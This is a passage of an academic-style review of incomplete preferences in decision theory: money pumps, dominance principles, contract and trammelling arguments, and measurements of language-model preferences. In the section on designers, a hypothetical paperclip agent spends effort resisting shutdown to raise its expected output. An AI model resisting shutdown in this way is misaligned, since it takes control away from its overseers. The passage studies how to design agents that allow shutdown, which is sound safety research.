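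Bales and colleagues illustrate the stronger version with a choice between a sure A+ and a gamble that gives A in one state and B in the other. They find it intuitive that you must take the sure A+. The stronger version seems less plausible when we apply it to the careers and make B very likely. You would have to choose accounting with an extra dollar over a 99 per cent chance of being a musician and a 1 per cent chance of plain accounting. But you would also have to give up plain accounting for a 99 per cent chance of being a musician and a 1 per cent chance of accounting with an extra dollar. A dollar would move you from one career to the other, although you are supposed to be unable to rank them. In the rest of their paper, Bales and colleagues defend only the weaker principle.

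One of Hare's arguments for taking the right-hand box is that the dollar counts in its favour and nothing counts in favour of the other box. Bales and colleagues answer with a case in which counting benefits separately goes wrong. Your house has burned down, and a charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. A coin toss determines which of two boxes holds which voucher, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the charity adds a suit to both boxes. You want a suit together with the casual voucher far more than any other combination.

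| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | suit voucher, suit and dollar | casual voucher and dollar |
| Left | casual voucher and suit | suit voucher |

You should take the left-hand box, because only it can give you the combination you want, even though each box gives the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand box has a dollar. This is a good objection to adding up benefits one at a time, but it doesn't refute prospectism, which evaluates whole results and also favours the left-hand box if you want the combination enough. And in Hare's case, the dollar is worth the same whichever item comes with it.

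Francis and Gustafsson reject the appeal to a better-informed self. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. You know your informed self will prefer one of them, but you should be indifferent now. So it isn't always right to adopt an attitude you know you would have with full information, and we need a special reason to do so when the attitude is a lack of preference.

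They ask instead which considerations favour each gamble. Suppose the items are careers as a lawyer and a poet. The two boxes offer the same prospects of fulfilling work, and the right-hand box is better for money, so you should take it. The same method supports Thornley's view of the case involving accounting and music. Pay favours keeping the accounting job, fulfilment favours the lottery, and a 5 per cent chance of another dollar barely changes how the two options compare on pay.

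Their verdict follows from stochastic dominance. For every possible result, the right-hand box gives at least as high a chance of something at least as preferred as that result, and for some results it gives a higher chance. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, calls this principle extremely modest, because it requires only preferring a given chance of something better to the same chance of something worse. It doesn't require the agent who holds A to swap, because keeping A gives a higher chance of something at least as good as A, while swapping gives a higher chance of something at least as good as A+.

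### Preferring a gamble to none of its prizes

Thornley's answer works for an agent that prefers a lottery whenever all its utility functions favour it. But such an agent can, strangely, prefer a gamble to a job even though it doesn't prefer either of the gamble's prizes to that job. Suppose it could also work in the accounts office of an orchestra, which scores 7.5 on both functions. It can't rank this job against accounting, which scores 10 and 6, or against music, which scores 6 and 10. But a coin toss between accounting and music averages 8 on both functions, so the agent prefers the coin toss to the orchestra job.

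In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) finds preferences like this bizarre in someone who doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake. He proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that a rational agent of this kind prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

His main example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. A tenth marble matters as much to her as a fourth, the same is true of matchsticks, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. She can't decide whether to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. We then offer her a coin toss that makes the first trade on heads and the second on tails. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But she doesn't prefer either trade to what she has.

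Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. In his argument, (4, −2) means a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles.

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and a coin toss that wins or loses four matchsticks. The same goes for a coin toss that wins or loses four marbles.
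2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. We improve this lottery by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She prefers the improved lottery to what she has.
4. An equal chance of (−4, 4) and (0, 4) is worth the same to her as a sure (−2, 4), since the two results differ only in matchsticks. Likewise, an equal chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth the same as a sure (4, −2).
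5. By independence, the improved lottery is worth the same to her as an equal chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the game we offered her.

So she must prefer the game to what she has, which Negative Dominance rules out. Lederman's more technical paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), shows that one can keep both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance in a fairly strong theory by giving up independence. He is not sure this is the right choice, because he would like an explanation of why independence should fail for someone like Mira.

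Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance instead. They compare a job that offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday with a mystery package that has an even chance of being $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. On average, the package gives $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. Someone who values money and holidays evenly would presumably choose the first job, even if they couldn't rank it against either of the package's possible outcomes. This seems sensible, because someone who can't say how much money makes up for a day's holiday can still see that the job offers more of both than the package does on average. It also makes the preference for a coin toss over the orchestra job look less strange.

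Negative Dominance doesn't settle the original dispute. One possible result of swapping is A+, which the agent prefers to A, so the principle allows but doesn't require the agent to prefer swapping. Mira's tastes do create a problem for Competitiveness. Suppose she can choose between two bets on the same coin toss. The first loses her four matchsticks on heads and wins her four matchsticks on tails. The second loses her two marbles on heads and wins her four marbles on tails. On average, the first is worth nothing and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, she plausibly can't rank the two results, so by Competitiveness she may choose the first.

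Even more oddly, Deferentialism allows Mira to refuse a coin toss that wins her a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails. She may use a different utility function in each state, so she can give matchsticks a weight of 1/1000 on heads and 999/1000 on tails. The hundred matchsticks then count for 0.1 and the lost one for 0.999. Lederman takes results like these as reasons to abandon Competitiveness and keep Negative Dominance.

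### An argument against gaps in value

In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears argue against many gaps in moral and prudential value. They combine a version of Negative Dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. They first presented the argument in *Share the Sugar* (2024).

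Two siblings illustrate the conflict. In the first lottery, a coin toss makes both of them accountants or both musicians. In the second, it decides which sibling becomes the accountant and which the musician, and each gets an extra dollar. The second lottery is better for each sibling, because the chance of each career is still even and the dollar is extra. But suppose we can't rank a family with one accountant and one musician against a family with two accountants or two musicians, even with the extra dollars. Then, by Negative Dominance, the second lottery is not better than the first.

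Adding the siblings' scores on our two utility functions shows that the gaps in this example are possible. Two accountants score 20 and 12, two musicians score 12 and 20, and one of each with the extra dollars scores 18 and 18. The mixed family therefore ranks above each of the other families on one function and below it on the other. But the first lottery is worth only 16 on both functions, so the second is better on both.

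People who believe in gaps can escape the argument by rejecting Negative Dominance, as Francis and Gustafsson do. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears also explore a framework that allows gaps and keeps independence. Their 2024 paper, *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, applies sets of utility functions to comparisons between populations of different sizes.

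Lederman thinks his puzzle about Mira should make us only a little more confident that preferences ought to be complete. In his view, the basic facts about what is better concern lives and outcomes, and they needn't make it easy to choose between gambles. A life may contain friendship or achievement, but not expected friendship. So an untidy ranking of gambles may be little evidence about whether the ranking of lives has gaps.

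### Whether the size of the gap matters

The principles in this dispute don't depend on how large an improvement is. Thornley's cycle works with a sweetening of one cent, as long as the gap is wide enough that the options remain unranked after it. Lederman's proof works for any quantity of marbles and matchsticks, provided that Mira can't rank the trades. If passing up a pseudodominant lottery were irrational, it would be equally irrational for an agent with a gap of a few cents and one with a gap of $30,000. But the principle leads to cycles, so it doesn't show that either agent is irrational.

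Size does affect how good a chance the agent needs before it prefers to swap. Suppose A may be worth up to *d* dollars more than B, and A+ is worth *s* dollars more than A. If the agent cares about average value in dollars, it prefers to swap when the chance of A+ is more than *d* / (*d* + *s*). For a one-dollar sweetening:

| Most that A could exceed B by | Chance of A+ needed |
|---|---|
| 10 cents | about 9% |
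| $10 | about 91% |
| $10,000 | about 99.99% |

In the first row, an agent that turned down a 20 per cent chance of the dollar would act against its own preferences. As the gap narrows, the agent accepts more of these chances, but having the gap is not irrational at any width.

Limited precision about probabilities matters in Hare's case. If A could be worth up to $10,000 more than B, and B up to $20,000 more than A, the extra dollar makes the right-hand box preferable only when the chance that A is on the right is between 49.995 and 50.0025 per cent. An agent that knows this chance only to the nearest percentage point can't tell whether it should prefer the right-hand box, unless it has reason to treat the coin as exactly fair. If A and B could each be worth at most $10 more than the other, the range is 45 to 55 per cent, and the agent can much more easily tell whether the chance falls within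 it.

If a gap comes from imprecise measurement, the commenter's dominance argument is even weaker. An agent that knows the values of the egg and the album only to within $10 doesn't rank the album below the egg, but the album might really be worth $10 less. In that case, swapping the egg for the album, with a 50 per cent chance of later getting the egg back plus a dollar, would lose the agent $4.50 on average. If the album were worth $10 more, swapping would gain it $5.50. The more precise self the commenter described would know which was true, and in the first case would keep the egg.

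## Would the agent, its designer or its training fill in the gaps?

An agent might lose the gaps in its preferences even if it could keep them without making a mistake. It might complete its own preferences, its designer might build it without gaps, or training might remove them because agents with gaps score worse. These pressures can conflict. An agent may see no benefit in filling a gap that its designer wants to remove, and a designer may want gaps that ordinary training tends to remove.

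### The contract argument

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with gaps can improve its position by committing to trades it would otherwise refuse. They return to John and David, who swap their shared pizza only if both prefer the new one. *Why Not Subagents?* gives each of them utilities for the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

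Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy for it, and the other half they start with anchovy. Whenever they hold anchovy, there is then a 50 per cent chance that someone offers them pepperoni for it. Without an agreement, they refuse every offer, because John vetoes the swap to anchovy and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
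|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every trade | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept every trade | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Accepting every trade does not change the chance of anchovy, the topping they disagree about. It only replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which they both prefer. So both would sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gaps between these toppings.

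The chances are even because pepperoni offers arrive half the time. If they arrived 80 per cent of the time, accepting everything would cut the chance of anchovy to 20 per cent, which is worse for David. The contract can correct for this with a random draw in which David gives up his veto with probability 5/8, so that the chance of pepperoni is again 0.8 × 5/8 = 1/2. If the offers arrived only 25 per cent of the time, there would be too much anchovy for John, so he would give up his veto with probability 2/3. They would then get mushroom 1/3 of the time, anchovy 1/2 and pepperoni 1/6. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some such probability always exists, because the chance of anchovy changes smoothly as either probability goes from 0 to 1.

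They call preferences strongly incomplete when the system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. This is a preferential gap in the sense used here. They also show that if no such trio exists, we can sort the options into groups of ties and number the groups in order, so a utility function describes the system. They conclude that gaps are unstable, because another contract can improve the system's position until no gaps remain and the system maximises utility.

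### When there is no contract to sign

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and list several of its weak points. One is that John and David may disagree about which offers are coming. Suppose John expects a pepperoni offer 10 per cent of the time and David expects one every time. Let *q* be the probability that John gives up his veto, and *r* the probability that David gives up his. John expects to gain only if *r* is more than 5*q*/(1 + *q*), and David only if *r* is less than 2*q*/(1 + *q*), so no contract of this kind can satisfy both. John and David could bet against each other instead, and Wentworth and Lorell think bets or insurance might rescue the argument.

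The offers may also never come. If nobody trades pepperoni for anchovy, the contract has nothing to shift, and Wentworth accepted in the exchange that the system would then have no preference between its old and its completed preferences. But he suspected that the small examples used against him rely on an unstated assumption that most trades never happen. He expected this to matter much less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade. That seems right for pizzas and shares, but less convincing for choices that people can't reverse, as career choices often are. Someone who leaves accounting for music at fifty is unlikely to be offered a better accounting job in return for giving up music.

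Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations private, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a trade whenever both could gain, unless it has an outside subsidy. This obstacle to contracting is more serious for two people than for two parts of one mind, which may have no secrets from each other.

Even without secrets, each member of a committee may be tempted to keep its veto. Suppose one member values A at $10 more than B, and the other values B at $10 more than A. Half the time the committee holds A and can swap it for B plus a dollar. Half the time it holds B and can swap it for A plus a dollar. If we count each member's less preferred item as worth nothing, their average gains are:

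| | Second member keeps veto | Second member gives up veto |
|---|---|---|
| First member keeps veto | $5 each | $10.50 and $0.50 |
| First member gives up veto | $0.50 and $10.50 | $6 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each member does better by keeping its veto whatever the other does, but both would do better if they gave up their vetoes. Committees can escape it if their members deal with each other repeatedly, can make a binding commitment, or reason so similarly that they will make the same choice. So the pressure to complete preferences should be strongest in systems whose parts are similar or can bind each other, such as one agent at different times.

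An agent with gaps doesn't have to refuse every trade it can't rank. The arguments so far assume that it does, because they treat the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. That is a natural model of a market or of a couple sharing one pizza, but it need not describe a single agent.

### Whether the agent has a reason of its own

Thornley's main reply was that an agent already gets the gain if it plans ahead. In the pizza example, both utility functions rank accepting every trade above refusing every trade. An agent that compares whole plans will therefore accept every trade, without a contract or any change to its preferences.

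But if the agent plans only after finding that it holds anchovy, waiting for pepperoni and accepting it would raise the average on John's utilities from 1 to 2 but lower it on David's from 3 to 2.5, so the agent may refuse. To be sure of the gain, it has to plan before it knows which pizza it will start with, and then keep to the plan. Such a plan works much like a contract, except that it covers only these trades and the agent can choose differently next time.

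The commenter tried to restore the pressure by adding a choice before the single-sweetening pump, in which the agent gives up A for B to reach A+. The agent would first decide whether to complete its preferences. Suppose it would otherwise toss a coin at each step, ending up with A half the time and with B and A+ a quarter of the time each. If it commits to taking B first, it ends up with B or A+, half the time each. The commenter at first thought this settled the matter, but some of the A results have turned into B, so the new lottery only pseudodominates the old one. The commenter then changed the second step too, so that the agent takes A+ three times in four:

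| | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its gap and tosses coins | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Commits to the revised choices | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Now the chance of B is unchanged and A has become A+. If A+ is worth a dollar more than A, a trader could charge the agent up to 50 cents for the option to commit.

The commenter later withdrew part of this argument. They were now about 80 per cent sure that an agent following the Caprice Rule never ends up with A when it could have had A+, and so has nothing to gain from modifying itself. The argument still applies to the agent that tosses coins, but that agent would have to look far enough ahead to buy the commitment and then not look ahead when trading. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is strange in a single agent.

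An agent with no reason to fill a gap may also have no reason to keep it. An agent that prefers one option to another will usually resist having that preference reversed, because its future self would then choose the option it now likes less. It has no such reason to resist filling a gap. If it came to prefer the egg to the album, it would choose the egg, which it doesn't now like less than the album. Thornley regards this as a serious limitation for anyone who wants an agent's gaps to last. A little outside influence might be enough to remove them.

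The agent may have a reason to mind its gaps being filled after all. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that competent agents won't pay to shift probability between options they have no preference between. If a wheel decided your ice-cream flavour and you had no preference between any of the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Suppose a coin toss decides whether our agent gets the egg or the album, and for 50 cents it can raise the chance of the egg from 50 to 60 per cent. On Thornley's principle, it will refuse. If it had completed its preferences by valuing the egg at $7 more than the album, it would pay, because the shift would be worth 70 cents. The agent can foresee that filling the gap would lead it to pay for the shift, which it now disprefers, so it has some reason to keep the gap.

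The principle requires more than agreement among utility functions. On a function that values the egg at $10 more than the album, the shift is worth a dollar, so an agent that ranks options only when all its functions agree would leave the bribe unranked and lack this reason. The philosopher Timothy L. Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson known for his work on vagueness) has argued more generally that agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them, since filling them leads to other choices that look bad given the agent's current preferences. Thornley said in the exchange that the short version of this argument hadn't convinced him.

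### How past choices narrow later ones

An agent might also complete its preferences without deciding to. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. The agent avoids money pumps by considering which options it has turned down, and each refusal limits what it can accept later.

Suppose our agent knows the values of the egg and the album to within $10 each. It holds the album and turns down the egg with $5. Under Thornley's policy, it can't later accept the egg with less than $5, because it prefers the offer it refused. It will still take the egg with more than $10. The range in which it can choose freely has shrunk from $20 wide to $5 wide, between $5 and $10. If it then turns down the egg with $8, only $2 of the range is left. The agent would now seem nearly as decisive as one with complete preferences, though its ranking would depend on the order in which it received offers.

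One participant in the exchange described this as completing preferences lazily, one decision at a time. Thornley agreed it could happen, but pointed out that the agent would first have to choose from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. An agent that starts afresh with each new series of trades would also no longer be bound by its earlier choices.

Petersen's result sets a firmer limit, since at least one option from each separate group stays open. That limit doesn't cover the egg and the album, because a large enough payment closes the gap between them. A designer could try to build an agent whose options do sort into separate groups.

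### What a designer would want

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a far-sighted designer might set the preferences of an agent that will be short-sighted when it trades. Thornley grants that such a designer can sometimes do better by completing the agent's preferences. But he argues that this differs from the traditional conclusion that capable agents would see the problem and correct it themselves. The designer also needs to know which trades are likely.

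Suppose the agent will face one of two pumps. In the A+ pump, it chooses between A and B, and choosing B leads to A+. In the B+ pump, it faces the same first choice, but choosing A leads to B+. It can't tell them apart, and it chooses A with probability *p*. It misses an improvement if it chooses A in the A+ pump or B in the B+ pump. If the two pumps are equally likely, the chance of this is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

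The designer can change *p* by committing the agent to A or to B, but the answer stays at one half.

If the A+ pump has a 60 per cent chance, committing the agent to B lowers the chance of missing an improvement to 40 per cent. It also changes what the agent receives. Assume the agent always accepts the later offer:

| | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin first | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
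| Always take B first | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

With the commitment, the agent gets A+ instead of A 30 per cent of the time, but B instead of B+ 20 per cent of the time. If both improvements are worth $1, the designer gains ten cents on average. If B+ is instead worth $2 more than B, the designer loses ten cents on average, even though the agent misses improvements less often. To do better than either policy, the designer would have to give the agent some foresight, and an agent with enough foresight doesn't need the commitment.

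Some designers want their agents to have gaps in their preferences. Thornley wants artificial agents that don't resist shutdown, and he proposes training them to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time before someone shuts the agent down. The agent would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either one was. These gaps don't come from limited precision, so more precision wouldn't close them. They also sort the agent's options into separate groups by length, as Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

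In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| | Shut down early | Shut down late | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, no paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases. Using his principle about making sacrifices to shift probability, Thornley proves that the agent will allow shutdown here. It makes 0.6 fewer paperclips on average than it could have, and the designer gladly accepts that loss.

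Such an agent might never face a choice that involves the gaps in its preferences once it is in use. Thornley expects any competent agent to assign some probability to every length of life, whatever it does. Its choices would then always be between lotteries over the same set of lengths, and he holds that its preferences between those are complete. The gaps still matter because they determine how it ranks these lotteries.

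### Selection and training

Katja Grace, who founded the AI Impacts project, argued in 2021 that incoherence creates pressure to change. She was answering Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour fits some utility function, so money-pump arguments can't show that an agent will pursue goals. Grace replied that an agent whose choices undercut each other still does worse by its own standards, so both the agent and anyone who wants it to be effective have a reason to change it. This pressure can exist without ever making the agent's preferences complete. For gaps, its strength presumably depends on how often the agent misses improvements and how much they are worth. It doesn't favour any particular way of filling the gaps.

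Bales examines the stronger claim that advanced AI would avoid exploitation altogether. The argument for it is that people will work hard to make such systems capable, less capable ones will fall out of use, and AI will help with the improvements. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these pressures should remove that weakness.

Bales doubts that the effort would go so far. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member's are consistent. Boards have kept majority voting, so either the danger of cycles is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Greater intelligence may not bring an agent closer to satisfying the axioms either. Many animals come closer than people do,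 perhaps because people have finer preferences about a more complicated world, which leaves more room for inconsistency.

Bales also thinks that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. Someone can run a money pump only if they know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the right goods. Such a person could often use fraud or threats instead, which work just as well against an agent with complete preferences. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation, as well as effort that could go into other skills, such as understanding financial markets. Bales concludes that full immunity is probably not worth the effort and computation. He expects AI systems to move towards it mainly in situations that they often meet or in which exploitation is a serious risk.

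Bounded agents have another reason to fill gaps slowly, because doing it carelessly could create a cycle. Suppose an agent decides on Monday that the egg is better than the album, on Tuesday that the album is better than a teapot, and on Wednesday that the teapot is better than the egg. It has replaced harmless gaps with a cycle. Checking each new preference against all the others takes effort, and leaving the pair unranked avoids the risk.

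Training can remove gaps without any money pump. Thornley notes that developers often train agents in Markov decision processes, where the agent always knows its current state and each action earns a numerical reward. In these settings, some optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same state. On his behavioural definition, an agent lacks a preference only if it chooses at random, so an agent trained to follow such a policy has complete preferences.

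A single reward scale can't express gaps either, because options with the same number are ties, as with the pizzas. Thornley's training method avoids this problem by making the reward depend on past choices. The agent gets less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to vary them at random. He and his co-authors found that this worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents.

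### Measurements on language models

Training rarely reaches an optimum, so its actual results are worth checking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model pairs of outcomes in both orders, told it to answer only "A" or "B", and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

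Mazeika and colleagues asked whether preferences become more complete as models become more capable. They used the average confidence of a model's choices as a proxy for completeness, and found that it rose with capability. They interpret this rise as a form of emerging completeness, but add that confidence alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models.

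Because the models had to choose, this measure can't detect a gap. A model with a gap between the egg and the album looks decisive if it always names the egg, and indifferent if it names each half the time. A good fit to a utility function doesn't settle the question either. They describe each outcome by an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predict that the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

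Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the egg and the album both average 500, the egg with a dollar averages 501, and the standard deviation is 0.1 for either version of the egg and 10 for the album. The formula then predicts that the model almost always chooses the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, but chooses it over the album only 54 per cent of the time. This is just how an agent with a gap would behave if it chose at random between unranked options. The formula treats the gap as noise in the value of the album.

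Later measurements have also found a good fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven models and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. If models choose at random between outcomes that fall in a gap, that accuracy leaves little room for wide gaps among these outcomes. Narrow gaps could easily go undetected, since most pairs in a varied list are far apart in value. The study also found that the models' behaviour diverged from the fitted utilities.

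Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. They too found that preferences became stronger and more coherent as capability increased. Each choice was more than a stated preference because it determined which task the model performed, but the models still had to choose.

The strongest evidence against a single ranking comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). The researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. They then tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a model chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it chooses X over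 Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Any single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item satisfies this condition. In nearly every case, the models violated it by more than such noise could explain, and the inconsistency remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

A preferential gap would produce violations like these. Let X be the egg with a dollar, Y the egg and Z the album. An agent with a gap always chooses X over Y and chooses Y over Z half the time. The condition therefore requires it to choose X over Z every time, but it does so only half the time. A single ranking with more noise on some items than on others can also violate the condition, as in the example where the album has a large variance. The test therefore doesn't rule out every version of the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used.

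Neither explanation accounts for some of the results. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If each of these was its more frequent choice, the cycle could not come from a single ranking with independent normal noise, or from an agent that tosses a fair coin wherever its preferences have a gap.

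Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and draws one of them for each answer. This account often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Three equally likely rankings can produce a cycle, as in Bales's example of the board. If an agent with those rankings preferred one option to another only when all three agreed, it would have no preference between any two of the options. So the same rankings can produce gaps or cycles, depending on how the agent combines them.

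Several rankings needn't mean several sets of values. In the estimates, one small model needed the equivalent of 4.86 rankings for the populations of cities, and another needed 4.48 for half-lives. These questions have correct answers, so the extra rankings presumably come from different ways of guessing. Moral questions didn't always require several rankings either, since one of the larger models needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. The estimates are rough, because the method reliably recovered up to four rankings in artificial data but did worse with five.

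Giving models more possible answers would help, but only if those answers were used well. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a version of a moral dilemma test that lets models reply "Equal" or "Depends". The analysis reports how often they do so but excludes those replies when constructing the models' rankings, although they are the most likely to mark a gap. The "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that a model chooses something on the menu at all, so it isn't relevant here despite its name.

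Models may also be poor at saying that they can't decide. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice when somebody else's stated preferences leave two bundles of goods unranked. In one set of trials, two models almost never noticed, although they answered correctly whenever the preferences did rank the bundles. If models treat their own preferences the same way, they will report rankings that they don't have. Repeated choices in a sweetening test would avoid this problem, because a model can reveal a gap without recognising it.

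## How much value does a coarse scale of preference forgo?

The last claim in the finite-precision argument is that an agent with coarse preferences usually forgoes little value. Such an agent can tell options apart only roughly, so it will sometimes take the worse one. How much value it forgoes depends on how coarse its scale is and where its options come from. A simple model, which is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature, shows both effects.

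### Options that arrive by chance

Suppose two options have true values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent divides this range into *n* equal cells of width *d* = 1/*n* and sees only which cell each option falls in. It takes the option in the higher cell and tosses a coin if they share a cell. This is a rounding agent, so its unranked pairs are ties rather than gaps, but using it simplifies the arithmetic.

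The agent can go wrong only when the options share a cell, which happens with probability *d*. Two random points in a cell of width *d* are *d*/3 apart on average, and the coin picks the worse one half the time. The expected loss is therefore

*d* × *d*/3 × 1/2 = *d*²/6.

With a single cell, the agent always tosses a coin and gets 1/2 on average, while the better of the two options is worth 2/3 on average. The difference is 1/6, which matches the formula.

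Each extra bit (binary digit) of precision doubles the number of cells and cuts the loss to a quarter, because shared cells become half as common and half as costly. If values run from $0 to $10,000, the losses are:

| Bits | Cells | Cell width | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10,000 | $1,667 |
| 2 | 4 | $2,500 | $104 |
| 4 | 16 | $625 | $6.51 |
| 8 | 256 | $39.06 | 2.5 cents |

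An agent with gaps follows the same pattern. A threshold agent that overlooks differences of up to *t*, and tosses a coin when it does, loses *t*²/2 − *t*³/3 on average. With a threshold of $39.06, that is 7.6 cents a choice. This is three times what the 8-bit rounding agent loses, because the rounding agent can rank some close pairs that fall on opposite sides of a cell's edge.

The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made a similar point about firms in 1985. A firm's profit curve is nearly flat around the best price, so a firm that sets its price slightly wrong loses very little, and halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. They called this behaviour near-rational. In the model above, by contrast, the loss is small because the agent rarely meets two options it can't tell apart. Akerlof and Yellen also argued that errors too small for a firm to worry about can have much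 larger effects on the whole economy. Likewise, a coarse agent's own loss may be a poor guide to the losses its choices cause other people.

### Options that someone has selected

Now suppose an opponent who knows the cell boundaries chooses the options. The opponent can always offer the 8-bit agent two options from opposite ends of one cell. The agent loses about $39 whenever it takes the worse one, or about $19.50 on average if it tosses a fair coin. That average is 768 times its average loss when options arrive by chance. An extra bit now only halves the loss, because near-ties are certain instead of rare. Remembering rejected options, which protects an agent from repeated pumping, doesn't help here if every offer is new.

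Options can be close together even when no one intends harm. For example, a recruiter who shortlists two candidates has already removed the ones that were easy to rank. If the 8-bit agent sees only random pairs that share a cell, it loses an average of $6.51 per choice, the same as a 4-bit agent loses on unselected pairs.

Some of this selection happens automatically when the menu is long. Suppose the agent faces *m* random options and picks at random from those in the highest occupied cell. Its average loss is about *md*²/12, as long as there are no more options than cells. With 8 bits, it loses 25 cents when there are 20 options, $1.27 when there are 100, and about $10 when there are 1,000. With still longer menus, the loss approaches $19.50, because the top cell is full of options and the best of them lies near its upper edge.

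The model also assumes that values spread evenly over a known range. Suppose one choice in 10,000 is between options worth anything up to $10 million, while the agent's scale stops at $10,000. Its top cell holds everything above that, so it will nearly always toss a coin over these large choices and lose an average of about $1.67 million each time, or $167 per choice across all 10,000. The agent could stretch its 256 cells to cover $10 million, but each cell would then be about $39,000 wide and all its everyday options would fall into the same one. It would do better with cells that get wider as values rise.

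The formula doesn't apply to a gap where no correct ranking exists, because there is then no true value to measure a loss against. But an agent with several aims doesn't necessarily have such a gap. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, who might be exactly indifferent even though apples and oranges differ in kind.

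### Measuring the width of a gap

To apply this to real agents, we need to know how wide their gaps are. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measuring a gap by the distance between its two ends. Suppose an agent prefers a lottery to any sure sum below $4, prefers any sure sum above $9 to the lottery, and can't rank the lottery against the sums in between. Its "taste incompleteness" at that lottery is $5, which is the gap width as defined here.

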